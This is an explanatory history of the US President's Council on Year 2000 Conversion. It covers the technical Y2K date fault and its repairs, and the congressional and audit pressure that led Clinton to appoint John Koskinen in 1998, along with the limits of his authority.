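# The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion: A Coordinator Appointed Before the Harm

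## The two-digit date fault and why no one owned all of it

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion was a White House body that coordinated United States preparations for the Y2K problem. Computer systems that stored years as two digits could read 2000 as 1900, or fail on the date. President Bill Clinton created the Council by executive order on 4 February 1998, 23 months before that date, and it closed at the end of March 2000. John Koskinen, a former budget official, chaired it throughout. The IT Law Wiki summarises its charge as covering federal systems, the outside partners (mainly states) on which federal services relied, and businesses and other governments whose failures could hurt Americans. The case still interests people who study government because a president appointed a coordinator before a disaster forced him to, and because the date passed with so little visible damage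 that people disagree about what the work achieved. Koskinen offered the Council's methods to officials facing COVID-19 in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*.

### How two digits became a fault

Two-digit years began as a way to save money. Core memory for the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, cost about $1 a byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). By 1999, a dollar bought about a million bytes. Programmers also entered data on punched cards with 80 columns, one character to a column, so writing "35" for "1935" freed two columns per date. Few expected their programs to last. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by an engineer who had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, quotes Alan Greenspan, chairman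 of the Federal Reserve at the time of Y2K, on the programs he wrote in the 1960s and 1970s: "It never entered our minds" that they would run for more than a few years.

Programmers kept using two-digit years even after memory became cheap. New software had to exchange data with old software, so a program that stored four digits still had to send two to older programs. Converting between the two formats took extra code, which cost money and brought no benefit until the end of the century.

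A program that uses two-digit years might work out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1935, it correctly computes 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but in 2000 it computes 00 − 35 = −35.

What happens next depends on the rest of the program. If it accepts only positive ages, it may halt, and at least someone will notice. If it writes −35 into the person's file, the record is wrong, and so is every later calculation that uses it. Dodaro (1998) described one date error in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A military supply system had miscalculated a date and wrongly deactivated 90,000 inventory items, which took 400 hours of work to correct.

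A plausible wrong answer is harder to catch. If the age field has no room for a minus sign, the file may show a 65-year-old as 35, and a pension program could turn that person down without any sign of trouble. Thomas recounts that in 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. Her birth year was recorded as "88", and 92 − 88 = 4. A check on the range of ages would not have caught the error, because four is a valid age for a pupil.

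Programs also compare dates and sort by them. A credit card that expires in "00" appears to have expired in 1900. A new record dated "00" goes to the front of a file sorted by date, where later processing may never reach it. Because programs use future dates for card expiries, loan terms and renewals, many of these errors appeared years before 2000. Midnight at the end of 1999 was when the fault would affect the most systems at once.

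### Widening the field, or guessing the century

Remediation meant finding the affected systems, repairing or replacing them, and testing the result. The thorough repair was to widen the year to four digits in the stored data and in every program that read it. This removed the ambiguity for good, but large databases took a long time to convert, and any program still written for the two-digit field would misread the new one.

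Windowing, which was quicker, leaves the stored digits alone and adds a rule for reading them. If the programmer picks 30 as the dividing year, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It then correctly computes the age of the person born in 1935 as 2000 − 1935 = 65. For a person born in 1925, however, it reads 25 as 2025 and computes an age of −25. A 30-year mortgage signed in 2000 also fails, because the program reads its final year, 2030, as 1930. Any window covers exactly 100 years, so no single dividing year works for a pension file that holds both the birth date of a 90-year-old and the retirement date of a 20-year-old, which are more than 100 years apart.

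There was also no agreed place to put the divide. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem used 50 in its example, while some personal computers, according to Thomas, came with built-in software that divided at 80. The same stored digits then mean different years on different machines:

| Stored year | Divide at 30 | Divide at 50 | Divide at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
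| 35 | 1935 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 65 | 1965 | 1965 | 2065 |
| 85 | 1985 | 1985 | 1985 |

Each of these systems could pass its owner's tests and still misread a file from one of the others.

Another repair relied on weekdays and leap years repeating every 28 years. A system could treat 2000 as 1972 and add the 28 years back when it printed a result. Some organisations bought new software, and others planned to go back to paper. A universal repair tool was unlikely because programmers had used more than 500 languages in what one estimate put at 36 million programs.

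GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, defined a compliant system as one that could process dates accurately within and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, including leap years. It warned that testing might take over half of an agency's Y2K budget. It also said that formal testing generally finds 80 to 90 percent of software errors, and that the rest turn up in use. Even a repaired and tested system therefore needed a contingency plan for keeping the service running without it.

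### Leap days and hidden processors

The leap-year clause in GAO's definition dealt with a separate mistake. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, but a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Programmers who knew the whole rule handled 2000 correctly, and those who knew only the first part happened to get it right too. Those who knew the exception for century years but not the 400-year rule wrote programs with no 29 February 2000. Such a program goes straight from 28 February to 1 March, runs a day ahead from then on, and does not provide for the 366th day of the year.

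A leap-year error damaged equipment at an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996. The plant's control system subtracted the number of days already counted from 366, got zero, and shut the plant down because the program accepted only positive numbers. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the problem in time to override the system by hand. Thomas takes the case from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations in 1999, which estimated that this saved millions of dollars. The failure had nothing to do with the year 2000, but it shows that identical software can carry one fault to two sites and that a timely warning can prevent damage.

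The controllers in that plant were among many kinds of equipment that used embedded chips, which are processors built into other devices such as valve controllers, medical instruments, lifts and door locks. Business software had a known owner and sometimes readable code, but embedded chips often had neither. The Senate Special Committee found that in electric power, one circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from several makers, and two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different mixes. Only a small number would have a date fault, but engineers could not tell which without checking each one.

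Sometimes the only way to find out whether a system would fail was to set its clock forward. In 1997, Chrysler set the clock at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A spare controller was no protection against such a fault, because it usually had the same design and would fail in the same way.

### Why repairing one's own systems was not enough

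Disability benefits show how one organisation's two-digit dates became another's problem. State systems exchange records with the Social Security Administration, the federal agency that runs the programme. Federal benefit agencies exchange data with the Treasury, which deals with the banks that pay recipients.

Suppose the state widens its dates first, so that 12 June 1935 changes from 350612 to 19350612. If the federal program still takes six characters, it reads 193506, which is year 19, month 35, day 6. A check on months would reject the record and delay the payment. Without that check, the bad date passes into the federal file, and every character after it may be two places out of position. The state's repair breaks the exchange even though the state has done nothing wrong. The bank may have fixed everything it owns and still have no payment to credit.

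Partners could deal with a mismatch by agreeing on one format, writing a small program called a bridge to convert dates between an old format and a new one, or installing a filter to keep bad data out. State and federal officials agreed on a four-digit year at a meeting in Pennsylvania in October 1997, but Government Technology reported that they still had to work out how to certify compliance, how to build the bridges, and what to do where no bridge existed.

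Progress on data exchanges was slow. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), about half of federal agencies had not finished assessing their exchanges in the first quarter of 1998, and only two of 39 state-level organisations had finished. Ten agencies counted 702 exchanges with foreign governments and companies, and had agreed on a format for 98. These made up less than 1 percent of all the exchanges agencies reported, which puts the total above 70,000. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998), GAO concluded that flawed data from outside now seemed a greater threat than an agency's own code.

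Companies had reached a similar view. John Pasqua of the telephone company AT&T told a newspaper in January 1998, "We are only one link in the chain." Airlines and airports told the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, that their own compliance would not matter if the agency was not ready.

### Who held which part

By early 1998 many people were working on the Y2K problem, but each dealt with only part of it. The owner of a system could order its repair if the original code survived. Most suppliers kept their code to themselves, so owners who had bought their software often could not inspect the code and had to rely on warranties.

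The Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* notes that federal agencies had set up Y2K program offices. GAO wanted each agency's chief information officer to lead the effort, list the agency's systems, and identify the mission-critical ones, those essential to its main work. It also wanted agencies to notify everyone with whom they exchanged data. An agency could rewrite its own half of an exchange, but on its own authority it could do little about the other half beyond giving notice.

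Two bodies worked on the problem across agencies, but both had limited reach. A subcommittee of the chief information officers had helped write a single definition of compliance for government purchases and divided the common problems among eight subgroups. But agencies did not have to take part, and Dodaro found in March 1998 that the subgroups had not yet published plans with dates. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, collected quarterly progress reports from the major departments but did not ask 31 independent agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for reports until 9 March 1998.

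Outside the government, how much of the problem anyone was responsible for depended on the industry. Bank regulators had issued joint guidelines and could send examiners to see whether banks followed them. The SEC could require listed companies to disclose their Y2K risks, but this power was weaker, since some companies told Senate staff privately that they would rather pay a fine than watch their share price fall. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee ranked the heavily regulated industries of banking, insurance and investment furthest ahead, with health care, oil, farming and construction behind. This ranking suggests that supervision helped, but the evidence is weak. Banks also depend on computers more than farms do, and industries reported most of the readiness data themselves, which the committee compared to students grading their own tests.

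Even the bank regulators could check only part of the problem. The head of their joint council worried as much about borrowers as about banks, because a business whose systems failed might be unable to repay its loans. Bank examiners could not inspect that business's computers.

No one owned the rest of the problem. No one had the authority to set a date for both sides of a data exchange to test together, and GAO found that no one had set target dates for the steps after the first inventory and contact with partners. Much of the infrastructure that government relied on was in private or local hands, including some 3,200 independent electric utilities. Trade groups in securities, oil and gas, and aviation had begun to meet on the subject, but according to Koskinen's account in Government Executive, company lawyers were warning against sharing information because they feared antitrust charges,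 or lawsuits if the information proved wrong.

Foreign systems were even further from federal control. A September 1997 survey of 2,400 companies in 17 countries found that 30 percent had not started work on the problem. No American agency had general responsibility for prompting them. When GAO proposed that OMB have the chief information officers find out where trading partners lacked a forum on the problem, OMB replied that the officers were not the right place to begin.

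Dodaro told Congress in March 1998 that no comprehensive picture of the nation's readiness existed, so no official could have given the public a reliable account of it. Almost a year later, the Senate Special Committee complained that press coverage swung between survivalists and talk of a hoax, and conceded that it still could not tell households how much risk they faced.

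## How warnings produced a White House coordinator without a disaster

Peter de Jager, a Canadian technology consultant, published the best-known early warning about the Y2K problem in September 1993, more than four years before the White House put anyone in charge of it. His article, "Doomsday 2000", ran in the trade newspaper Computerworld. According to a later account in Slate, the experts he interviewed told him the computer industry was ignoring the problem. Many people doubted it was real, and those who believed in it felt no pressure to deal with something so far off. When de Jager asked audiences at industry meetings who was working on it, he considered himself lucky if one person in ten raised a hand. He had met the same attitude at IBM in 1977, when managers told him to relax because 2000 was 23 years away.

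De Jager wanted the owners of computer systems to start repairing them, and some companies did so over the next few years. In late 1995, officials from several federal agencies began meeting as a working group, the earliest federal step described in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of what the government learned from the effort. OMB also asked agencies to add a Y2K strategy to their five-year technology plans. Each agency still set its own pace, and most moved slowly.

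*Year 2000 Problem*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Nunno, 1999), lists the first congressional hearing on 16 April 1996. Steve Horn, a California Republican, held it as chairman of the House subcommittee on government management. Lawmakers heard that repairs might cost the federal government $30 billion and the world as much as $600 billion. The worldwide figure assumed $1 for each line of code that needed changing, with most of that dollar going to testing, according to a trade article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996). The rate was plausible, since Pennsylvania expected to pay about 75 cents a line to repair its payroll system, but people could only guess the number of lines worldwide.

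At the hearings, officials had to say in public what they were doing. *DoD and the Year 2000 Problem* (1996), a Defense Department news story from that April, reports that Emmett Paige Jr., an assistant secretary of defense, warned the parent committee of Horn's subcommittee that the problem could weaken military readiness unless the department moved quickly. Horn then surveyed 24 agencies, and in July he gave 14 of them a D or an F for their preparations.

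### A senator asks for someone in charge

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, heard of the problem early in 1996 and asked the Congressional Research Service how serious it was. The researchers reported in July that the pessimists had good reason to worry, and on 31 July Moynihan wrote to President Clinton about it (Moynihan, 1996).

Moynihan asked for a presidential aide to ensure that every federal agency, and every company doing business with the government, was compliant by 1 January 1999, with a year to spare. He had heard that the Pentagon was ahead of the other agencies, and he suggested that Clinton might put the military in command. On 25 September he told the Senate, "No word back yet," according to the Congressional Record.

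That day Moynihan introduced a bill for a 15-member commission that would report by the end of 1997. The president and the leaders of the two chambers of Congress would each choose five members. He introduced the bill again in January 1997. ProPublica lists 19 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no commission followed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later wrote that the July letter had proposed a commission, but in the passage Moynihan read into the Congressional Record, he had asked for an aide with a deadline. An aide could have spent most of 1997 pressing agencies to make repairs, when a commission might still have been studying the problem.

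State officials also wanted someone in Washington to take the lead. Daniel Houlihan, an officer of the association of state technology executives, complained in September 1996 that nobody was leading on a common solution. Yet states that had started early, such as Pennsylvania, feared that federal rules would arrive late and force them to redo finished work, a risk that grew the longer the government waited.

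Congress did pass a smaller measure in 1996, which ordered OMB to produce a cost estimate, a strategy and a timetable for federal systems. Moynihan's proposals drew more attention, but this requirement may have done more to bring about the Council, because lawmakers could later hold OMB to its own timetable.

In November 1996 the Chief Information Officers Council, a forum of agency technology heads, turned the interagency working group into its Year 2000 Committee. The committee met monthly and aimed to keep mission-critical systems working through the date change and to find work agencies could share. Senior officials now had a regular place to discuss the problem, but they relied on their own agencies for staff and money.

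### Missed deadlines and the call for a "czar"

GAO added the Y2K problem to its high-risk list in February 1997. Since 1990 it had used the list to name federal operations that were especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. Most entries described trouble that had already cost money. With Y2K, GAO wanted agencies to assess their exposure and plan repairs while they still had time. It also published the first draft of its Y2K guide for agencies.

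The listing prompted more of Congress to take an interest. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee held three hearings on the issues GAO had raised, and other committees began to question the agencies they oversaw. Some of this questioning had quick results. After a House hearing in June 1997 on computers and medical devices used by veterans, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to more than 13,000 manufacturers, telling them to correct date faults and notify buyers.

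OMB's first progress report to Congress showed how far behind the agencies were. Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997) reported that six of the 24 major agencies had missed the deadline for identifying which mission-critical systems needed work. The Transportation Department did not plan to start installing its repaired systems until January 2000. Sally Katzen, the OMB official who spoke for the government on the issue, told a House hearing on 10 July that she expected every agency to fix its mission-critical systems in time, but Joel Willemssen of GAO testified there that department heads had still not made the work a top priority.

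Five days later, four House members wrote to the White House. Republicans Horn and Constance Morella of Maryland, who chaired the House technology subcommittee, signed with Democrats Carolyn Maloney of New York and Bart Gordon of Tennessee. They asked Clinton to appoint someone to lead the effort, to order agencies to give it the highest priority, and to tell the public about it. Morella said House leaders of both parties backed the idea of a "czar" because they were unhappy with OMB's supervision.

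OMB had no comment on the letter. Until then, when people asked for a Y2K chief, administration officials had replied that the job was Katzen's. But Katzen could give Y2K only part of her time, because she also ran the OMB office that reviews federal regulations. By GAO's count in 2000, that office handled 3,000 to 5,000 agency requests a year to collect information, and reviewed about 500 rules.

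Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, came to make the same request through his work on banking. He chaired the Senate subcommittee on financial services and technology, and early in 1997 he and the chairman of the full banking committee asked six financial regulators about their preparations. Their replies varied so much in quality that he began holding hearings that July. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, a Democrat on the subcommittee, quickly supported him. On 10 November Bennett introduced a bill requiring companies to tell shareholders more about their readiness, and the SEC increased its efforts while the bill was pending.

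That same month Bennett wrote to Clinton about the lack of national leadership. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which he later chaired, he proposed a "czar" who would oversee federal compliance and start a joint effort by government and business. Moynihan's aide would have dealt with companies only if they had business with the government. Bennett wanted someone who could also deal with the rest of the economy, which his own subcommittee was struggling to reach.

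Clinton signed the order creating the Council on 4 February 1998. That day, Horn's and Morella's subcommittees held a hearing on whether the Federal Aviation Administration would be ready, and whether flights might be delayed or cancelled if it was not. The order gave Congress the single coordinator it had asked for, with the wider reach Bennett wanted. Clinton did not give his first major speech on the subject until July 1998, five months after the order and a year after the House letter. Route Fifty's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998) called it the administration's most public statement to that point. Clinton therefore appointed his coordinator before he had made much effort to alarm or reassure voters, which suggests most of the pressure came from inside government.

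### What took the place of a disaster

A disaster persuades doubters that a danger is real and makes further delay hard to defend. The fixed date of the Year 2000 problem had some of the same effect. OMB told GAO in 2000 that a finite problem with a fixed deadline had been much simpler to handle than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. Aidan Davison and John Phillimore, environmental researchers in Australia whose paper Slate describes, argued that governments deal better with a single event than with a lasting problem such as climate change. People could also plan backwards from a fixed date. Pennsylvania's technology chief, Larry Olson, reckoned in 1996 that organisations had to finish their repairs by the end of 1998 to leave time to run the systems and catch serious errors.

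But the date was just as fixed in 1993, when people in the industry saw its distance as a reason to wait, so the date alone cannot explain why Clinton acted in 1998 and not in 1996. The date became more useful once officials had set earlier deadlines for each stage of the repairs. An agency that missed one of these in 1997 failed publicly while it could still recover. Lawmakers could confront officials with a missed deadline much as they might have with an accident.

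Tests helped convince doubters, because anyone could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. Dodaro told Congress that when the Pentagon did this with the Global Command Control System, which officers used to follow events on the battlefield, the system failed. Software companies also found problems. In July 1996 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, assured a newspaper reader that the company's software would not cause problems. By September Microsoft had found that Access 95, a database program less than 18 months old, mishandled two-digit dates after 1999. The Wall Street Journal reported that many other software companies first denied having any problems, then called back a few days later to admit to some.

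These checks proved that the fault existed, but they could not show how much damage it would do across a country. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still could not judge this in February 1999. The timing also doesn't suggest that tests prompted the call for a coordinator. Moynihan wrote to Clinton because of a research report, several weeks before newspapers reported Microsoft's trouble. Tests were more useful for answering people who called the problem imaginary.

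The effect of auditors is easier to trace. In the year before the Council's first hearing in March 1998, GAO issued more than two dozen reports on federal readiness, and agencies agreed to almost all of its recommendations. GAO cannot give agencies orders, but lawmakers used its detailed findings to question officials whose accounts of their own progress would otherwise have gone unchallenged.

Lawyers put more pressure on companies than on the White House. Horn's and Morella's subcommittees had examined industry's liability in September 1996. In July 1997 Dodd and Bennett suggested a law to penalise firms that sold technology with the date fault, according to Washington Technology (1997). By that November, the Congressional Record Index (1997) included an article headlined "Threat of Computer Glitch in 2000 Has Lawyers Seeing Dollar Signs". The prospect of lawsuits gave companies a reason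 to repair their systems, but also to say little about their progress. It made a national coordinator more useful but did little to get one appointed.

The legislators' persistence explains the appointment better than anything else on the list. They asked for a coordinator in July 1996, July 1997 and November 1997, and between requests they held hearings, graded agencies and required reports from OMB. GAO wrote in 2000 that OMB and the agencies had dramatically increased their attention to the problem at the urging of congressional leaders and others. Because members of both parties were asking, the White House could not dismiss the request as a partisan attack or expect its own party to drop the subject.

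GAO's 2000 review and the Senate committee's account of Bennett's letter both describe events from Congress's side, and neither establishes what changed minds in the White House. GAO works for Congress and addressed its review to Horn. Bennett chaired the Senate committee, and its account records only that the order followed his letter by three months. It does seem clear that the White House had to be pushed. Moynihan waited at least eight weeks for a reply to his letter, and in mid-1997 officials still thought Katzen's office was enough. Slate describes the Republican Congress and the Democratic White House as agreeing on the need for a huge federal task force, which fits 1998 better than the two years before it.

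The last possible explanation is that nobody wanted to keep the fault. Davison pointed out that people saw it as a simple design error, and that hardly anyone argued that society should give up computers to get rid of it. The computer industry was used to replacing and patching its products, so a president who appointed a Y2K coordinator had no industry to fight. Some businesses even had an interest in repair. The Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, lobbied Congress to pay more attention to the problem and was also setting up a programme to certify firms that did repairs.

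The order met little resistance partly because no one had an interest in keeping the fault, but that did not give it supporters. The Senate committee thought that leaders had put off the problem because it was unfamiliar, competed poorly for attention with trade agreements and military operations, and cost money that was hard to justify to taxpayers or shareholders. Few people wanted their names attached to a repair effort that might fail, so the order still depended on someone who wanted it enough to keep asking.

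### Late, but in time

The Council was created after some failures, but before the widespread ones that people feared. In August 1997, GAO reported on the date error that had already occurred in the military supply system. Moynihan and the House members had written their letters by then, so that case did not start the campaign for a coordinator. "Before the harm" is a fair description if it means harm on a national scale.

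It is harder to call the appointment early. GAO wrote that the federal government "was slow initially". If Clinton had appointed an aide when Moynihan asked, the aide would have had 29 months to meet the senator's target of January 1999. Fewer than 11 months remained when Clinton signed the order. In *On All Shores*, Moynihan (1997) had told the Senate in June 1997 that British officials and financial experts already thought it was too late to solve the problem completely.

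The agencies had also used their time badly. Gartner, a technology research firm, advised organisations to spend no more than about a quarter of their Y2K effort on recognising the problem and assessing their systems. The Air Force had spent over 45 percent of its available time on those stages. Six weeks after the order, Dodaro warned that agencies would not fix all their mission-critical systems before the deadline at their current pace.

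There were arguments for delaying some repairs, but they gave little reason to delay appointing a coordinator. OMB later observed that companies had developed tools that partly automated the repairs, which eased fears of a shortage of programmers and meant that anyone who started later could use better tools. Forecasts of catastrophe were also open to doubt. Moynihan (1997), in *The Rallying Cry of the Economist*, reported that the magazine thought much of the alarm was overstated, although even its lowest cost estimate, $52 billion, made this probably the worst problem the computer industry had faced. A coordinator appointed in 1996 could have settled data formats and identified the most important systems while the tools improved.

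The agencies eventually recovered, and OMB reported in December 1999 that 99.9 percent of the major departments' mission-critical systems were compliant. They recovered partly because they had not waited for the Council. Some had started work in 1996 or earlier, and the Year 2000 Committee, GAO's guide and OMB's reports were all in place before the chair arrived. If federal work had begun only with the order, and agencies had left the year Olson recommended for running the repaired systems, they would have had 11 months to find and repair everything. OMB also tightened the schedule early in 1998, moving the target for installing repaired systems from November 1999 to March 1999.

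De Jager and Moynihan showed foresight, as did the auditors who listed the problem as high-risk three years before 2000. The White House responded late, 18 months after Moynihan first asked for an aide, but the delay was tolerable because others had already started the work.

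## What the Council's chair could and could not do

Koskinen started work on 9 March 1998, nearly five weeks after Clinton signed Executive Order 13073. He was answerable for far more systems than he controlled. In an interview with Government Executive (1998) on his first day, he called the job "one of the world's great bag-holder positions", because people would blame him if systems failed and give him little credit if they kept running.

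### The order, clause by clause

The White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), the published text of the order, begins with four duties for federal agencies. They had to "assure" that the Y2K problem disrupted no critical federal program, and "assist and cooperate with" state, local and tribal governments that used federal data or technology or did critical work for federal agencies. They also had to "cooperate" with the private operators of critical systems, including banking, telecommunications, public health, transport and electric power, and "communicate" with foreign governments to raise awareness and encourage joint arrangements.

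The wording follows the limits of a president's authority. Clinton required agencies to repair their own computers, but he could not order a state, a private utility or a foreign stock exchange to do the same, so he asked agencies to make an effort with them.

The chair had to be an Assistant to the President, the top rank on the White House staff. Every cabinet department had a seat on the Council, and the chair could add other agencies. He also appointed the vice chair. Katzen, who had run the earlier effort and had just left OMB for the White House's National Economic Council, stayed involved as vice chair.

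Clinton told the chair to oversee agencies so that their systems would run smoothly through 2000, and to speak for the executive branch at home and abroad. The chair also had to coordinate federal policy toward state, local and tribal governments, which meant taking over much of Katzen's work with the states, according to Nextgov's *White House Turns Attention to Local Government Y2K Crisis; Forms Federal Council* (1998). With industry, his task was to "promote appropriate Federal roles". That phrase was broad enough to let him approach any business, but it didn't specify what he could ask of it. Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Czar* (1998) reported that he planned to spend about half his time on groups outside the federal government, a change of policy for an administration that had concentrated on its own systems.

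The chair and the director of OMB had to report jointly to the president on agencies' progress at least once a quarter. This made the chair work with the office that oversaw agency budgets, and the head of a department that fell behind could expect Clinton to hear about the delay.

The chair could "identify" the agency resources he needed, and agency heads had to provide information, support and staff when he asked. Both powers applied only as far as existing law allowed, so he could not override Congress's decisions about how agencies spent their money. Each department also had to send an official with enough authority and experience to commit its resources, so that members would not need to check with their superiors first. Ten existing councils, including the National Security Council and the Chief Information Officers Council, had to help the chair on request.

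The order gave Koskinen no regulatory power over companies. He could not make a business repair a system, test it or disclose its condition, and he could not command a governor. If an agency head ignored him, he could only complain to the president, since the order set no penalty and its last section said it could not be used as grounds for a lawsuit. The order also set no deadline for finishing repairs, though OMB set one separately. In March 1998 the administration said it might seek a law giving some agencies a stronger role in overseeing repairs by insurers, financial institutions and other firms, according to Nextgov's *White House mulls Year 2000 legislation* (1998).

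Koskinen told a House hearing that month that the Council would work through outreach, coordination and "jawboning", meaning persuasion. Government Executive (1998) reported that the Council would have no operational responsibilities.

### A small staff, and money in other hands

Koskinen began with two professionals and one assistant. He told Washington Technology in April 1998 that he expected the Council to cost less than $2 million over the next two years, and possibly less than $1 million. OMB then expected agencies to spend $4.7 billion on repairs, so even the higher figure was less than a twentieth of one percent of that amount. These were early estimates, but they show that he intended to run a small office, with the agencies doing the repairs and their representatives doing much of the Council's work.

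*Y2K czar rolls up his sleeves* (Ferris, 1998) described a speech in which Koskinen, the Council's chair, told federal contractors that the White House might move staff from one agency to rescue repairs at another, waive rules that got in the way, and ask Congress to postpone laws that required new programming. He said that budgets were no excuse for failure, because the White House could find billions of dollars if it had to.

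Congress, however, controlled the money. Clinton's budget for 1999 requested about $1 billion for Y2K work across the agencies. By July 1998 some House subcommittees had tried to move the request into a separate emergency fund, and members were arguing over whether to cut other spending to pay for it. Koskinen said at a White House briefing that he did not mind where the money came from, but that some agencies might miss their deadlines if they did not have it by 1 October (*Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998). He was still worried a month later, saying, "If this money gets tied up in the endgame, that's a real problem" (Route Fifty, *Squabbles over date code funding threaten fixes, year 2000 czar says*, 1998).

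The chair had no power to give agencies the money they badly needed, but he lobbied for it, and in October Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency funds. OMB reviewed each agency's request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury Department told GAO that without this money and the freedom to move its own funds around, it could not have made some of its critical systems compliant.

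### How Koskinen made up for it

Koskinen already knew the agencies from his three years as OMB's deputy director for management, which ended in July 1997. In that job he worked on how the government bought and managed computers, and he coordinated every agency's response to the government shutdowns of 1995. He was also at OMB when officials formed the first interagency working group on the Y2K problem.

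The chair spent his first weeks visiting agency heads, and by July 1998 he had met 43 of them. In his later account in Government Executive, he says he let them send anyone to the Council who knew the agency broadly and could make decisions on the spot. The order already required members with authority, but by asking in person he made it harder for an agency head to send a junior official.

The order defined "agency" broadly enough to include independent regulators, and the chair could add them to the Council. But bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission usually resist White House direction, so Koskinen asked them to join, and he says they all agreed. Their membership partly made up for his lack of power over business, because he now met regularly with officials whose agencies could examine a bank or demand a statement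 from a listed company.

After OMB listed six agencies as making too little progress, Koskinen announced that he would also join their senior managers' meetings each month. The six were the Agency for International Development and the departments of Defense, Energy, Education, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. He said he brought no "great new insights" and mainly wanted to make sure they had the support they needed.

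Koskinen pressed for permission to postpone other work, because programmers changing a payment formula, for example, could not repair dates at the same time. The agency that runs Medicare put off changes required by the Balanced Budget Act, and the Federal Aviation Administration delayed some upgrades. Congress agreed to delay parts of a law reforming the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Koskinen could argue for these delays, but the IRS still needed Congress to change the dates in the law.

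It is harder to tell how much Koskinen's presence helped the agencies that were behind. Defense officials later said their turning point came in August 1998, when the secretary ordered his commanders and managers to treat the Y2K problem as a major threat to military readiness. Koskinen had announced his monthly visits by then and may have helped bring this about. But the department also credited its auditors, who issued more than 200 reports on Y2K.

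### GAO's 11 recommendations

GAO wanted the chair to be firmer, and its draft report in early 1998 recommended that the Council "direct or require" agencies to act in several areas. Koskinen replied that he would choose among asking the right questions, ordering specific steps and working cooperatively, according to Nextgov's *OMB responds to Year 2000 criticism* (1998). In the final version, published on 30 April, GAO praised the Council's creation but said the Council must use its influence to make sure agencies prevented disruptions, Route Fifty reported. GAO also found that the Council lacked the information to judge how well agencies were doing, according to Nextgov's *GAO gives Y2K council advice* (1998).

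The report made 11 recommendations to the chair. Dodaro's agency later marked all of them "Closed – Implemented", but its notes show that some were only partly carried out:

| What GAO asked the chair to do | What followed |
|---|---|
| Set government-wide priorities | OMB named 42 high-impact programs, later 43, in March 1999 |
| Name lead agencies to ensure tests across organisations | OMB gave each program a lead agency and asked it to plan with its partners; the plans could include joint tests |
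| Make more agencies report | OMB questioned 41 more organisations and told nine of them to report quarterly |
| Require progress reports on replacement systems | OMB asked how agencies kept replacements on schedule, but not what stage they had reached |
| Define the work in each stage of repair | OMB told agencies to follow existing guidance |
| Require contingency plans for core work | OMB asked for them and adopted GAO's draft guide |
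| Require independent checks on agencies | Agencies had to have a strategy for checks and report on it quarterly |
| Ensure agencies joined the Year 2000 Committee, and that its subgroups had plans, milestones and means of enforcement | All large agencies and some smaller ones took part |
| Develop a personnel strategy | The chair wrote none, but the federal personnel office made it easier to rehire retired staff |
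| Build a picture of national readiness | Sector working groups began assessments in October 1998, and the first quarterly summary came out in January 1999 |
| Set up forums with each major economic sector | Agencies worked with trade associations, and the chair formed a group of senior advisers from companies |

OMB took the main step on most of the recommendations about federal agencies, in some cases in March and April 1998, while the report was still a draft. This division of labour suited a chair with three employees, but it makes the results hard to credit to the Council alone.

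The first recommendation took the longest to carry out. GAO wanted government-wide priorities so that agencies would repair the most important systems first. OMB issued its list on 26 March 1999, five days before its deadline for finishing repairs to mission-critical systems. The list could still guide testing and contingency plans, but it came too late to set the order of most repairs.

Information on the whole country's readiness was also slow to arrive. In *Koskinen* (1998), an interview Government Executive published that May, the chair argued against a national assessment because sending out detailed questionnaires and getting reliable answers would take too long. He preferred to get the information from trade associations. In June GAO told Congress that the Council had adopted several recommendations but still lacked enough information on replacement systems. The following January,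 GAO (1999) urged the Council to keep pursuing missing information on railways, health care and local police. An accompanying GAO statement said there was still no comprehensive picture of the nation's readiness, a complaint Dodaro had made ten months earlier.

### Was the Council too weak?

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, had made a harsher criticism before Koskinen started. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, an online book he updated that March, Yardeni (1998) said the Council might do more harm than good by giving the false impression that the administration was moving fast enough. He put the chance of a severe global recession at 60 percent, though he admitted there was "nothing scientific" about the figure.

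Yardeni complained mainly that the chair lacked the authority to act decisively. The work stayed with individual agencies. Each agency decided which of its systems were critical and could drop a late system from the list to make its progress look better. Koskinen wanted only a small staff, and his March starting date suggested no hurry. Yardeni called for a central "war-room" and a second council, which would assess the risk of failures in services such as power, banking and telecommunications and write national contingency plans.

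He got some facts wrong. He called Koskinen the deputy director of OMB, then noted a few lines later that Koskinen had left government in 1997. He also wrote that the order limited the Council to overseeing the executive branch, but the order's text also covers states, industry and foreign governments.

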